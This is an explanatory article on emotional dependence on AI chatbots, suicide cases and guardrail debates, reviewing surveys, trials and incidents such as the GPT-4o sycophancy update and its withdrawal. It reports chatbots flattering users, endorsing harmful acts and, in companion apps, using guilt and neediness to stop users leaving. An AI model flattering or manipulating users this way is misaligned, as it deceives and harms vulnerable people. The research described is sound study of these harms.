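# Chatbot Dependency, Suicide and the Demand for AI Guardrails

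## What is the concern, and who confides in chatbots?

AI chatbots are computer programs that hold conversations in ordinary language. People use them mostly for information, work and entertainment, but a sizeable minority also talk to them about loneliness, family quarrels and sometimes the wish to die. Since 2023, several families have said that long, intimate conversations with a chatbot contributed to a relative's suicide, and some have sued the companies. Legislators in the United States and elsewhere have responded by proposing guardrails, a loose term for technical, design or legal limits meant to keep chatbots from causing harm.

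The debate mixes two concerns, emotional dependence and suicide. Emotionally dependent users rely on a chatbot for comfort or company so heavily that they are distressed without it or it displaces other people. The fear about suicide is that a chatbot may contribute to a death by deepening a user's suicidal thinking or failing to direct the user to human help. A person can depend on a chatbot for years without thinking of suicide, and a person in crisis may be using one for the first time. The remedies also differ. A hotline number does little for a lonely user who is not suicidal, and limiting daily use is little help when a crisis fits into a single conversation. Press coverage tends to combine the two concerns because relatives in the best-known cases allege both.

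### From ELIZA to the Chai case

People confided in programs long before modern AI. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. It searched the user's sentence for keywords and turned the sentence back as a question. A user who mentioned their mother, for example, got a prompt to say more about their family. Weizenbaum recounted in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that his secretary, who had watched him build the program, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it alone. He was alarmed by how quickly sensible people took to ELIZA, and became one of the best-known critics of AI.

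Replika, an app from the San Francisco company Luka, lets users design an AI friend or partner. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. Luka removed erotic role-play from the app the same month. Users complained that a companion they had known for months had turned cold overnight. Many described grief on the app's Reddit forum, where moderators posted links to suicide prevention services. In March Luka restored the old behaviour for people who had joined before February. Because dependence includes distress at losing the product, the episode is decent evidence that some users had become dependent, though the number cannot be estimated from forum posts.

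Also in March 2023, the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported that a father of two in his thirties, whom it called Pierre, had died by suicide. He had grown severely anxious about climate change, and for about six weeks he had talked intensively with Eliza, a character on Chai, an app that offers a range of chatbot personalities. His widow told the paper that he would still be alive without those conversations. That is her judgement, not a court's finding, and she also said that his anxiety began before he used the chatbot. The company behind Chai said it had since added a message pointing users in distress to help.

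### How a chatbot produces a reply

Unlike ELIZA, whose rules fitted on a few pages, a modern chatbot runs on a large language model, which has no such rules to read. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of a bill on children and chatbots, describes how developers build these models. They break a vast body of text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and have the model predict the next token in an incomplete sequence. Whenever the prediction is wrong, the training process adjusts the strengths of the model's internal connections, and it repeats this until the model can reliably imitate human writing.

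The model generates a reply through the same operation. When a user sends a message, the software sends the model the conversation so far, usually with hidden instructions from the company. The model computes a probability for each possible next token, the software selects one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the reply is complete. The reply isn't written in advance, and normally nobody reads it before the user does. The same message can produce different replies on different days, which makes it hard for a company to promise that its product will never give a particular reply.

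A model trained only to continue text makes a poor conversationalist, so developers tune it on human ratings. Usually, people pick the better of two replies, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers adjust the chatbot so that its replies score higher with the second model. This tuning produces much of the patient, encouraging manner that users notice. It also produces some of the sycophancy, the tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users at the expense of truth or their own interest, because people often rate agreement highly.

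A chatbot's persona is a written description of a character, with a name, a history and a way of speaking. The software places it ahead of the conversation so that the model is most likely to reply in that character's voice. Memory, in most products, means that the software saves notes or old messages and inserts them into later chats; the model does not change between conversations. This lets a current chatbot ask on Tuesday about the job interview that the user mentioned on Sunday, which ELIZA could not do because it began every session from nothing.

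### Companion chatbots and general-purpose assistants

A companion chatbot is one designed for, or capable of, a continuing human-like relationship with its user. Replika and Character.AI are examples. In a presentation on teenagers and AI companions, Michael Robb described Character.AI as a service where users create or talk to characters such as fictional personas, celebrities and anime figures. Companion apps often let users choose a companion's looks and temperament, and some send notifications to start a conversation. Companies sell general-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, for many tasks, and people also use them for emotional support.

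The line between companion chatbots and general-purpose ones is clearer in how they are advertised than in how they are used. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection counts general-purpose models as possible companions because many write in the first person, use emotional language and recall earlier chats. It also notes that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has promoted ChatGPT's ability to "act like a friend".

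*Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), found that 44% of US adults use ChatGPT and 3% use Character.AI, a specialised companion app. Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) found a similar gap among the adults it classed as companion users, of whom 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8% had used Character.AI. Elon asked which chatbots these people used, not which they confided in, so the figures do not show where the confiding happens. Still, a law that covered only specialised apps would probably miss most of it. A law that defines companions by what a system can do may also cover tutoring tools, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) points out.

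This blur also makes a widely repeated statistic hard to interpret. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) drew on a survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, which defined companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want". Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) explained that this could include ChatGPT and Claude. But the questionnaire, in the wording Robb presented, also told teenagers that the survey was not about homework helpers. A 15-year-old who had used ChatGPT for essays and, once, to talk about a bad day could reasonably have answered yes or no.

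### How many people confide in chatbots

Newer surveys avoid some of this trouble by asking what people use chatbots for. Pew and Elon surveyed adults, and KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, asked about mental health in particular. The main sources on younger people are Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), for which Courthouse News gave the sample size; Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026); and *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, a peer-reviewed study by McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) in *JAMA Pediatrics*. The most recent figures come from a worldwide Gallup study that Gault (2026) reported in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*.

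| Survey | Sample and date | Use asked about | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues | 5,119 US adults, 17–23 February 2026 | Ever use chatbots "for emotional support or advice"; "for companionship" | 10%; 4% |
| KFF | 1,343 US adults, 24 February–2 March 2026 | AI for mental health information or advice in the past year; to talk through personal mental health concerns | 16%; 9% |
| Elon University | US adult internet users, 18–22 May 2026 | Any of seven social or personal uses in the past six months, amusement included | 27% |
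| Pew Research Center | 1,458 US teenagers aged 13–17, 25 September–9 October 2025 | Ever used chatbots for emotional support or advice; for casual conversation | 12%; 16% |
| McBain and colleagues | 1,009 Americans aged 12–21, November 2025 | Chatbots for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% |
| Common Sense Media | 1,204 US children aged 9–17, 18–26 March 2026 | AI for "discussing your feelings or personal problems" | 37% of AI users, or about 32% of all |
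| Gault, on Gallup | More than 16,000 young people worldwide, published November 2026 | Having an AI companion | 33% |

Most of the spread in these estimates comes from how the questions were worded. Elon's 27% is far above Pew's 4% largely because it includes broader uses of AI; two-thirds of Elon's group had used it to entertain themselves. Only 20% of the group had turned to it when lonely, or about 5% of adults online. About 32% of the group had discussed their feelings with it, or about 9% of adults online, compared with Pew's 10% for emotional support. On similar questions, the two surveys nearly agree: roughly one American adult in ten has used a chatbot for emotional support, and about one in twenty for company.

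Chatbot use for emotional support and mental health advice varies with age and access to care. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) found that 20% of adults under 30 say they get emotional support from chatbots, compared with 2% of those aged 65 and over. In the KFF poll, 30% of uninsured adults had used AI for mental health advice, compared with 14% of insured adults. Fewer than half of all adults who had used AI this way went on to see a mental health professional.

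The practice is growing among the young. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), which announced the *JAMA Pediatrics* study, compares the 19.2% with 13.1% in a similar survey a year earlier. A similar share, 19.8%, had received professional counselling. Of those who asked chatbots for advice, 43% did so at least monthly and 63% had told nobody. Although 92% found the advice at least somewhat helpful, the researchers caution that this may reflect the chatbots' flattery more than the quality of the advice.

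Most children confide in chatbots only occasionally. In Common Sense Media's survey, 13% of young AI users discussed feelings or problems with AI at least once a week. Asked whom they would go to first with such a problem, 56% of children chose a trusted adult, 32% a friend and 5% a chatbot. The Gallup study found that about 93% of its respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so having an AI companion rarely means having no friends. Chatterjee (2026), in *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots*, reported in late October that most children say they use chatbots for homework and when stressed, lonely or anxious. Because that summary combines homework with emotional uses, it doesn't show how many children turn to chatbots for comfort.

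### Heavy use, attachment and dependence

These surveys measured things close to emotional dependence as defined above, but not dependence itself. Much of the alarm in public debate comes from treating the two as the same.

Heavy use of a chatbot does not necessarily mean attachment, which is an emotional bond. In Pew's survey, 24% of US adults used chatbots daily and 4% almost constantly, but an accountant who consults one all day about spreadsheets may feel nothing for it. Among the companion users Elon University surveyed, 31% considered their chatbot a friend, and 24% would miss it a lot if they could no longer talk to it about personal matters. Such a bond can coexist with a full social life. In the same group, 59% would rather talk with friends or family, and 11% would rather talk with AI.

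Dependence begins when losing the chatbot causes distress or when the chatbot replaces other people. The closest measure of distress comes from Common Sense Media, which found that 20% of young AI users, and 42% of daily users, would find a month without AI hard. But the question covered every kind of AI, including homework help and search summaries, and a pupil who dreads writing essays without AI is not emotionally dependent on it. On displacement, Gottfried and colleagues asked chatbot users how chatbots affected their relationships with other people. About 15% thought chatbots hurt those relationships, 13% thought they helped, and 72% saw no effect. People are poor judges of such effects in themselves, and the most dependent may be the least willing to admit it, so the true number of dependent users could be well above what a survey would find.

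### Suicidal thoughts, plans and attempts

Suicidal ideation means thinking about ending one's life, with or without a plan or intent. It ranges from a passing wish not to wake up to persistent, detailed thoughts. Planning means working out how or when one would act. An attempt is a non-fatal act of self-injury with at least some intent to die. Self-harm without that intent is a different behaviour, though it raises the risk of a later attempt. Most people who have suicidal thoughts never make an attempt, and help at any of these stages can save a life. In the United States anyone can call or text 988, the Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, and many other countries have a similar service.

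A count of users who mention suicide to a chatbot is therefore mostly a count of people with ideation, and on its own it is weak evidence about attempts or deaths. Several people who wrote free-text answers for Elon University volunteered that they tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts. One of them valued being able to do so "without fear of judgment or action", whereas a friend or doctor who heard the same words might well have acted.

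## How could a chatbot make someone dependent on it?

People confide most easily in a listener who doesn't judge them, and developers train chatbots in ways that tend to produce one. Critics suspect that flattery, human-like behaviour and tactics that keep users from leaving turn this ease into dependence. Experiments give each idea some support, but most lasted between a single sitting and a few weeks and measured something short of dependence, such as trust, a stated wish to return or extra minutes of chat.

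### Sycophancy

Sycophancy comes largely from tuning models on human ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that users' approval is only one of several "reward signals" that make up the score of a ChatGPT response. Others measure whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe, and each signal has a weight that sets how much it counts.

Training a chatbot on user ratings can make it flatter people even if nobody at the company wants it to. Suppose a user describes a quarrel with a sister and asks who was right. If users give a thumbs-up to "you were" more often than to "she has a point", and their approval counts for enough in the training score, the model will drift towards siding with the user.

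In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time, more sycophantic. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April, and users complained almost at once that the chatbot was calling them geniuses. One user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI admitted that the update had also been "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". The company changed the model's hidden instructions late on 27 April and began restoring an earlier version the next day. Plaintiffs have since argued that such sycophancy is a design defect.

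OpenAI first said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, in an explanation that a user reposted on the company's forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). In a longer account, it said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. None of the company's pre-launch checks tested for sycophancy. It did run A/B tests, which give a new version to a small share of users and compare their reactions. Those users liked the update, but a test of what users like will tend to pass a model that flatters them.

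The best evidence on how flattery affects users comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), by Cheng, Lee and colleagues at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. They first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On 3,027 requests for everyday advice, the models did so about 49% more often than human advisers. In a separate test, the researchers gave the models 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful acts, such as lying or forging a signature. The models endorsed 47% on average, with no human rate for comparison. That average leaves out replies that took no clear side, and the typical model took a side on only about 1,400 of the statements. On 2,000 Reddit posts where other readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The team ran these tests between March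 and August 2025, on models that companies have since replaced.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of chat with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. Those who got the endorsing chatbot were about 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to make amends. They also trusted it 8% to 9% more and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. Some described it as "objective" or "fair".

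This is good evidence that people prefer a flattering chatbot to a disapproving one, but weaker evidence that they prefer it to one that gives ordinary balanced advice. The experiment had no neutral chatbot, and the critical one was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", according to a preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Some of the gap may therefore reflect a dislike of being scolded. A stated intention to return after one conversation is also far from proof of the dependence named in the article's title.

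### Human-like cues

Flattery can work without a human-like voice. Cheng and colleagues also compared warm, chatty replies with neutral, machine-like ones, and found that the style didn't change people's view of who was right or their stated wish to return. If human-like cues matter, they probably do so by encouraging attachment over many conversations.

Small cues are enough to make a program seem more like a person. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) describes an experiment, published by Araujo in 2018, in which some people chatted with "Jamie", a chatbot that wrote informally, and others with one that had a machine-style name and wrote formally. People found Jamie more human and felt more as though someone was there, and that feeling strengthened their emotional connection to the company behind the chatbot.

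*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) is the strongest test of whether a chatbot that acts like a friend creates attachment. It reports randomised trials with 3,534 participants, and random assignment makes it better evidence than any survey of existing users. The researchers made a model more or less eager for a relationship with the user by steering it, which means shifting its internal activity in a chosen direction while it writes, and followed people over four weeks. The relationship-seeking versions appealed to people less over time, but signs of attachment grew, and so did people's intention to seek AI companionship in future. Psychologists distinguish "liking" something from "wanting" it, and dependence can begin when people want something more while liking it less. The effect peaked with moderately relationship-seeking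 models, so a rule against only the most effusive chatbots could miss the ones people get most attached to. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to psychological or social health. However, wanting more AI companionship is not the same as being unable to give it up.

The evidence that a chatbot's voice makes people dependent is weaker than the anecdotes suggest. When OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for a month, voice made no difference, and the people who used ChatGPT most fared worst. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI acknowledged ChatGPT's human-like voice could promote attachment in some users. In the *New York Times* investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported that outside testers of an early version told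 it "I'll miss you" when the testing ended.

The evidence on memory is mostly correlational. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes a study by Hu and colleagues in which users who found their AI companion more personalised and more human also reported stronger attachment. The attachment could come first, since people who are fond of a companion may see more personality in it. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) cites a study that followed 25 Replika users for 12 weeks and found that relationships generally formed gradually, through continued conversation. Memory plausibly helps with that. It also makes leaving harder, because a user who switches to another chatbot has to explain their life again. OpenAI has said that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

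A chatbot replies every time, while a friend may be asleep at three in the morning or tired of hearing about the same breakup. This constant availability could weaken the habit of turning to other people, though it could equally help someone who has nobody to call at that hour. The argument that it makes people dependent rests more on reasoning than on experiment.

Some users are more inclined than others to see a chatbot as human. In the 21-day study *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people who began with a stronger desire for social connection saw the chatbot as more human throughout. The correlation with how lonely people were at the start was close to zero. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (2026) reviewed 35 studies and concluded that human-like qualities are part of both how these systems are designed and how children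 of different ages make sense of them.

### Tactics that prolong a session

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before closing the app, and some apps respond by trying to keep them from leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six companion apps by having GPT-4o play the user. GPT-4o exchanged four messages with a companion, then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers repeated this 200 times per app and sorted the companions' replies by hand. They counted a reply as manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel guilty, hinted at something the user would miss, or implied that the user needed permission to leave.

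| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The widely quoted 37% is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish, a wellness app, lowers the average to about 31%. All of these goodbyes came from a script after a very short chat, so the figures don't show how often long-term users get such replies.

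To find out whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. People who got a neutral farewell sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed another 16 seconds. Those who were told that the chatbot had one more thing to say sent 3.6 more messages and stayed 98 seconds. The claim that manipulation increases engagement "up to 14×" comes from this result, although the difference in time was only about a minute and a half. People who got a needy plea ("I exist solely for you, remember?") sent just under one more message and stayed 42 seconds.

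The hint kept people chatting by making them curious. Anger explained some of the extra messages after every manipulative reply, as people wrote back to object. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued past the goodbye, and in three-quarters of them the user repeated that they were leaving, often politely. In a follow-up with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen, so it doesn't depend on an existing bond.

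These experiments show that a chatbot can keep a stranger in a conversation for an extra minute or two. They did not test whether repeated delays make anyone dependent, and De Freitas and colleagues list long-term effects as an open question. The researchers also don't know whether developers wrote these tactics into the chatbots or the tactics emerged from training. On Character.AI, a possessive reply may come from a persona that a user wrote to be possessive.

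### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Protests spread within hours under the hashtag #keep4o. One student told Sam Altman that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares Japanese and English comments, quotes a Japanese user who had "cried all morning" and others who complained only about uneven performance. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users within days.

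OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT for the second and final time on 13 February 2026. When OpenAI (2026) announced this on 29 January, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Most ChatGPT users were on the free version and could not select GPT-4o, so that share understates its popularity among those who could. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reported that users again described GPT-4o as a companion or a substitute for a therapist, and its successors as "cold" and "soulless". Some tried to build their own copies, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*.

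As with Replika in 2023, the sincere reactions suggest some users had become dependent, this time on a general-purpose assistant, but they don't show how many. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first protest, which came from only 381 accounts. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, while 13% described relying on it for work. Lai cautions that people write such posts for an audience and may exaggerate their grief. Many users were angry at having the choice taken away, as people can be with any product. Wu, who studied 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026, found a similar mixture of relationships, doubts about the replacement and objections to how OpenAI handled the change.

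The posts also can't show what caused the attachment. Sycophancy may not be the reason, since OpenAI had already withdrawn the most flattering version in April, more than three months before the first protest. Users may have missed the model's warmth, its writing style or simply what they were used to. Grief also doesn't show that a relationship was harmful, since people grieve for good friends too.

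### Do companies design for dependence?

Companies have a financial reason to want users to come back. De Freitas and colleagues note that companion apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, all of which grow with use. Flourish, the only app in their test with no manipulative goodbyes, was also the only one without paid extras. It belongs to a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to consider more than profit. One app is little evidence of how incentives affect behavior, but it shows that a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them.

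Some of these tactics can also keep people chatting without making them more inclined to quit the app. De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 people different replies to a goodbye. Needy and controlling replies made people more inclined to quit, but a reply that hinted at something left to say did not, even though that tactic had kept people chatting longest. A company that ran ordinary tests of engagement and cancellations could therefore end up using it without anyone deciding to manipulate users.

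The most detailed internal evidence is about OpenAI. Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some of them anonymously. They reported that by April 2025, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success. The version that OpenAI released on 25 April, called HH internally, had stood out in testing because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH prolonged conversations and validated users too readily, but the company released it anyway. After the backlash, OpenAI went back to a March version. Altman had included that version among the "too sycophant-y" updates, but the company didn't want to lose its gains in mathematics, science and coding.

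OpenAI confirms much of this. It says that some expert testers felt the model was "slightly" off, that it launched the model because users had responded well, and that this was "the wrong call". The accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tone team had set up a chat channel to discuss that problem. The channel's messages could settle this if they become public.

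OpenAI denies that it tries to hook people. "Our goal isn't to hold your attention," it wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), adding that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. Some of its conduct fits the denial. It introduced reminders to take breaks, and it lost some popularity by replacing GPT-4o with a model that validated users less. But in the same statement, OpenAI said it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI later gave users controls for warmth and enthusiasm.

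This evidence supports the charge that OpenAI let approval and return rates outweigh a warning from its own staff, but it doesn't show that anyone there set out to make users dependent. Return rates are also a poor safeguard against dependence, because they don't distinguish a user who finds ChatGPT useful every day from one who can't stop opening it. There is less evidence about the companion apps. The case against them rests on how they make money and what their chatbots wrote to a scripted user, and neither shows what their developers intended.

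## Does using chatbots make people lonelier or more dependent?

Heavy chatbot users tend to be lonelier and more dependent, but this may be because lonely people use chatbots more. Experiments that can test whether chatbot use is the cause have mostly found small effects on loneliness and clearer effects on attachment. Almost all of these experiments followed adults for a month or less.

### The MIT and OpenAI trial

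*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiment, a four-week trial that the MIT Media Lab ran with OpenAI. The researchers gave people ChatGPT accounts and asked them to chat for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of ChatGPT and one of three kinds of task, making nine conditions. One version used only text, another spoke in an engaging manner, and the third spoke in a more distant, professional manner. Some people received a personal topic each day, such as reflecting on a treasured memory, some received a practical one, such as budgeting, and the rest talked about whatever they liked. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning use that seems compulsive or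 unhealthy.

The assigned conditions made no significant difference to any of these outcomes, but people who chose to use ChatGPT more tended to have worse outcomes. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a companion report led by OpenAI staff, divided participants into tenths by total use. The heaviest users were socialising less by the end of the month and had become more dependent.

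But the researchers randomised the version and the task, not the amount of use. Someone whose partner left in the second week might feel lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT more, and the data would look the same as if ChatGPT had caused the loneliness. In MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*, Fang said the researchers were wary of people concluding that heavier use would necessarily do harm.

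The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot. On average, participants were less lonely and socialised less by the end of the month, but ChatGPT may not have caused either change. Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited finished the trial, and those who dropped out may have fared differently. The researchers first measured dependence after a week of use, so they would have missed any that formed in the first few days.

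Phang and colleagues reported that, after adjusting for time spent chatting, people who used voice were less lonely and less dependent than those who typed. The trial's current abstract reports no such effect. The adjustment is risky because voice may itself change how long people chat, and comparing people who chatted for the same length of time can undo the balance that random assignment created.

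### How lonely users can make a chatbot look harmful

Chatbot use and loneliness can be correlated even if chatbots have no effect on loneliness. Suppose 200 of 1,000 adults are lonely, and half of the lonely adults use a chatbot for company, compared with a tenth of the others. Even if the chatbot changes nobody's loneliness, 100 of the 180 users (56%) are lonely, compared with 100 of the 820 non-users (12%).

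| | Lonely | Not lonely | Share who are lonely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a chatbot for company | 100 | 80 | 56% |
| Do not | 100 | 720 | 12% |

A survey of these people would find chatbot users more than four times as likely to be lonely as non-users. Now suppose the chatbot helps, and 20 of the 100 lonely users stop being lonely. Even then, 44% of users would be lonely, so a chatbot that did some good would look harmful.

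Following people over time reduces this problem, because researchers can compare people who started out equally lonely. But a bereavement during the study could still raise both loneliness and chatbot use.

The results can also depend on how researchers measure loneliness. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, increased use of chatbots for company predicted increased loneliness. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. Dunn says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* that turning to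 AI for company can "potentially exacerbate" loneliness. In the paper, Folk and Dunn are more cautious and warn that their analyses were exploratory.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found even less evidence of harm. It surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. How intensively people used chatbots at the start had no significant direct association with their later well-being, and the indirect association was only 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores vary). Intensive users tended to remain so, and those who did spent less time with others in person and had lower well-being. But the researchers measured time with others and well-being in the same final survey, so unhappy people may have withdrawn from others first and turned to chatbots afterwards.

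### What happens when people stop using AI

The best evidence that AI makes people lonelier comes from an experiment in which people stopped using it. Between May and July 2026, Zhao, Wang and colleagues paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants (*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, 2026). They randomly assigned some to stop for two weeks and a control group to stop for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked whether people had sent ChatGPT messages from other devices.

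Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the control group. A change of that size would move an average person from the 50th to about the 46th percentile of loneliness. The two-week group also reported seeing people in person more often and feeling better supported, but their mood and general well-being did not measurably improve. Two weeks after the experiment, when everyone could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among those who answered a follow-up survey.

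These people used ChatGPT mainly for work and other practical tasks. Only 3.2% of the conversations they shared with the researchers concerned relationships or personal reflection, so ChatGPT had probably replaced small requests for help more than friendship. Some participants said they had gone back to asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues. Losing these everyday exchanges is a different worry from emotional dependence, and it could affect far more people.

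How much people gained from stopping did not depend on how long they used ChatGPT each day, which suggests that heavy use was not the main problem. People who had held an account for longer did gain more. Perhaps AI gradually becomes part of people's routines, as Zhao and colleagues suggest, though people who signed up early may also differ in other ways.

The result is persuasive, but weaknesses in the study leave it open to doubt. Participants knew whether they had given up AI, which may have affected their answers, and 86% of the two-week group finished, compared with 74% of the control group. The main statistical model differed from the one the researchers had registered in advance, although an analysis closer to the original plan gave similar estimates. Everyone in the study had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the people most attached to it.

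### Flattering and friendly chatbots

Flattery from chatbots may affect how people feel about the people already in their lives. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week experiment with 1,364 Americans. Participants discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or had no chatbot. Including a neutral chatbot avoids the main weakness of earlier work by Cheng and colleagues, which compared flattery only with criticism.

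People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot ended up less satisfied with their real social contacts than those who talked to the neutral one. Their average satisfaction was 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70. The difference is small, and the researchers had registered the satisfaction measure as exploratory. It seems to come from comparison, because people were less satisfied the closer the chatbot came to making them feel as understood as their friends did. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot spent no less time with other people, but they became almost as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels, and 55% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one.

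*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, by Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, reports trials of relationship-seeking models. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday. Besides the model's friendliness, the researchers randomised whether people discussed personal matters or politics, and whether the model could draw on earlier chats.

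The friendlier versions made people sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale. Neither friendliness nor memory of earlier chats measurably affected people's emotional or social health. After the month, people who discussed personal matters had slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. Compared with another group who had talked to the model only once, though, those who discussed politics had improved and those who discussed personal matters had stayed the same, so the difference does not necessarily mean that personal conversations did harm. This comparison is weaker than the rest of the study because the researchers did not randomly assign people to that group.

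Kirk and colleagues also found that in 23% of participants, sadness at parting grew while liking for the chatbot fell, a pattern they regard as a sign of dependence forming. They estimated that one additional person would develop this pattern for every 23 who got a friendlier version instead of a colder one, or for every 11 when the friendlier version also discussed personal matters. These estimates show that design can affect attachment, but the 23% figure is not a rate of addiction. The researchers sorted everyone into one of four patterns, so even a slight change could count, and much of the sadness appeared in the last week, when people were about to lose access.

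### Measuring dependence

Psychologists have no agreed test for dependence on a chatbot. Many questionnaires adapt older ones about social media or smartphones and ask about craving, withdrawal or loss of interest in other activities. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that some of these questionnaires may fail to distinguish emotional dependence from practical reliance, which calls for a different kind of help.

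A high score is also a poor guide to someone's mental health. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* tested a Spanish version of one such scale. Students with signs of anxiety scored slightly higher, but the link disappeared after the researchers adjusted for students' social and academic backgrounds. Scores were not significantly linked to depression.

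### What companies' records show

Chat records avoid some of these problems because they show what people do, not just what they report. They suggest that emotional use is rare overall but very common among a few people. Phang and colleagues ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations to look for signs of loneliness, affection or dependence. Among about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most almost never showed a given sign. The top tenth showed it regularly, and a small number of people showed it in more than half of their conversations. An average across all users would almost completely hide this group.

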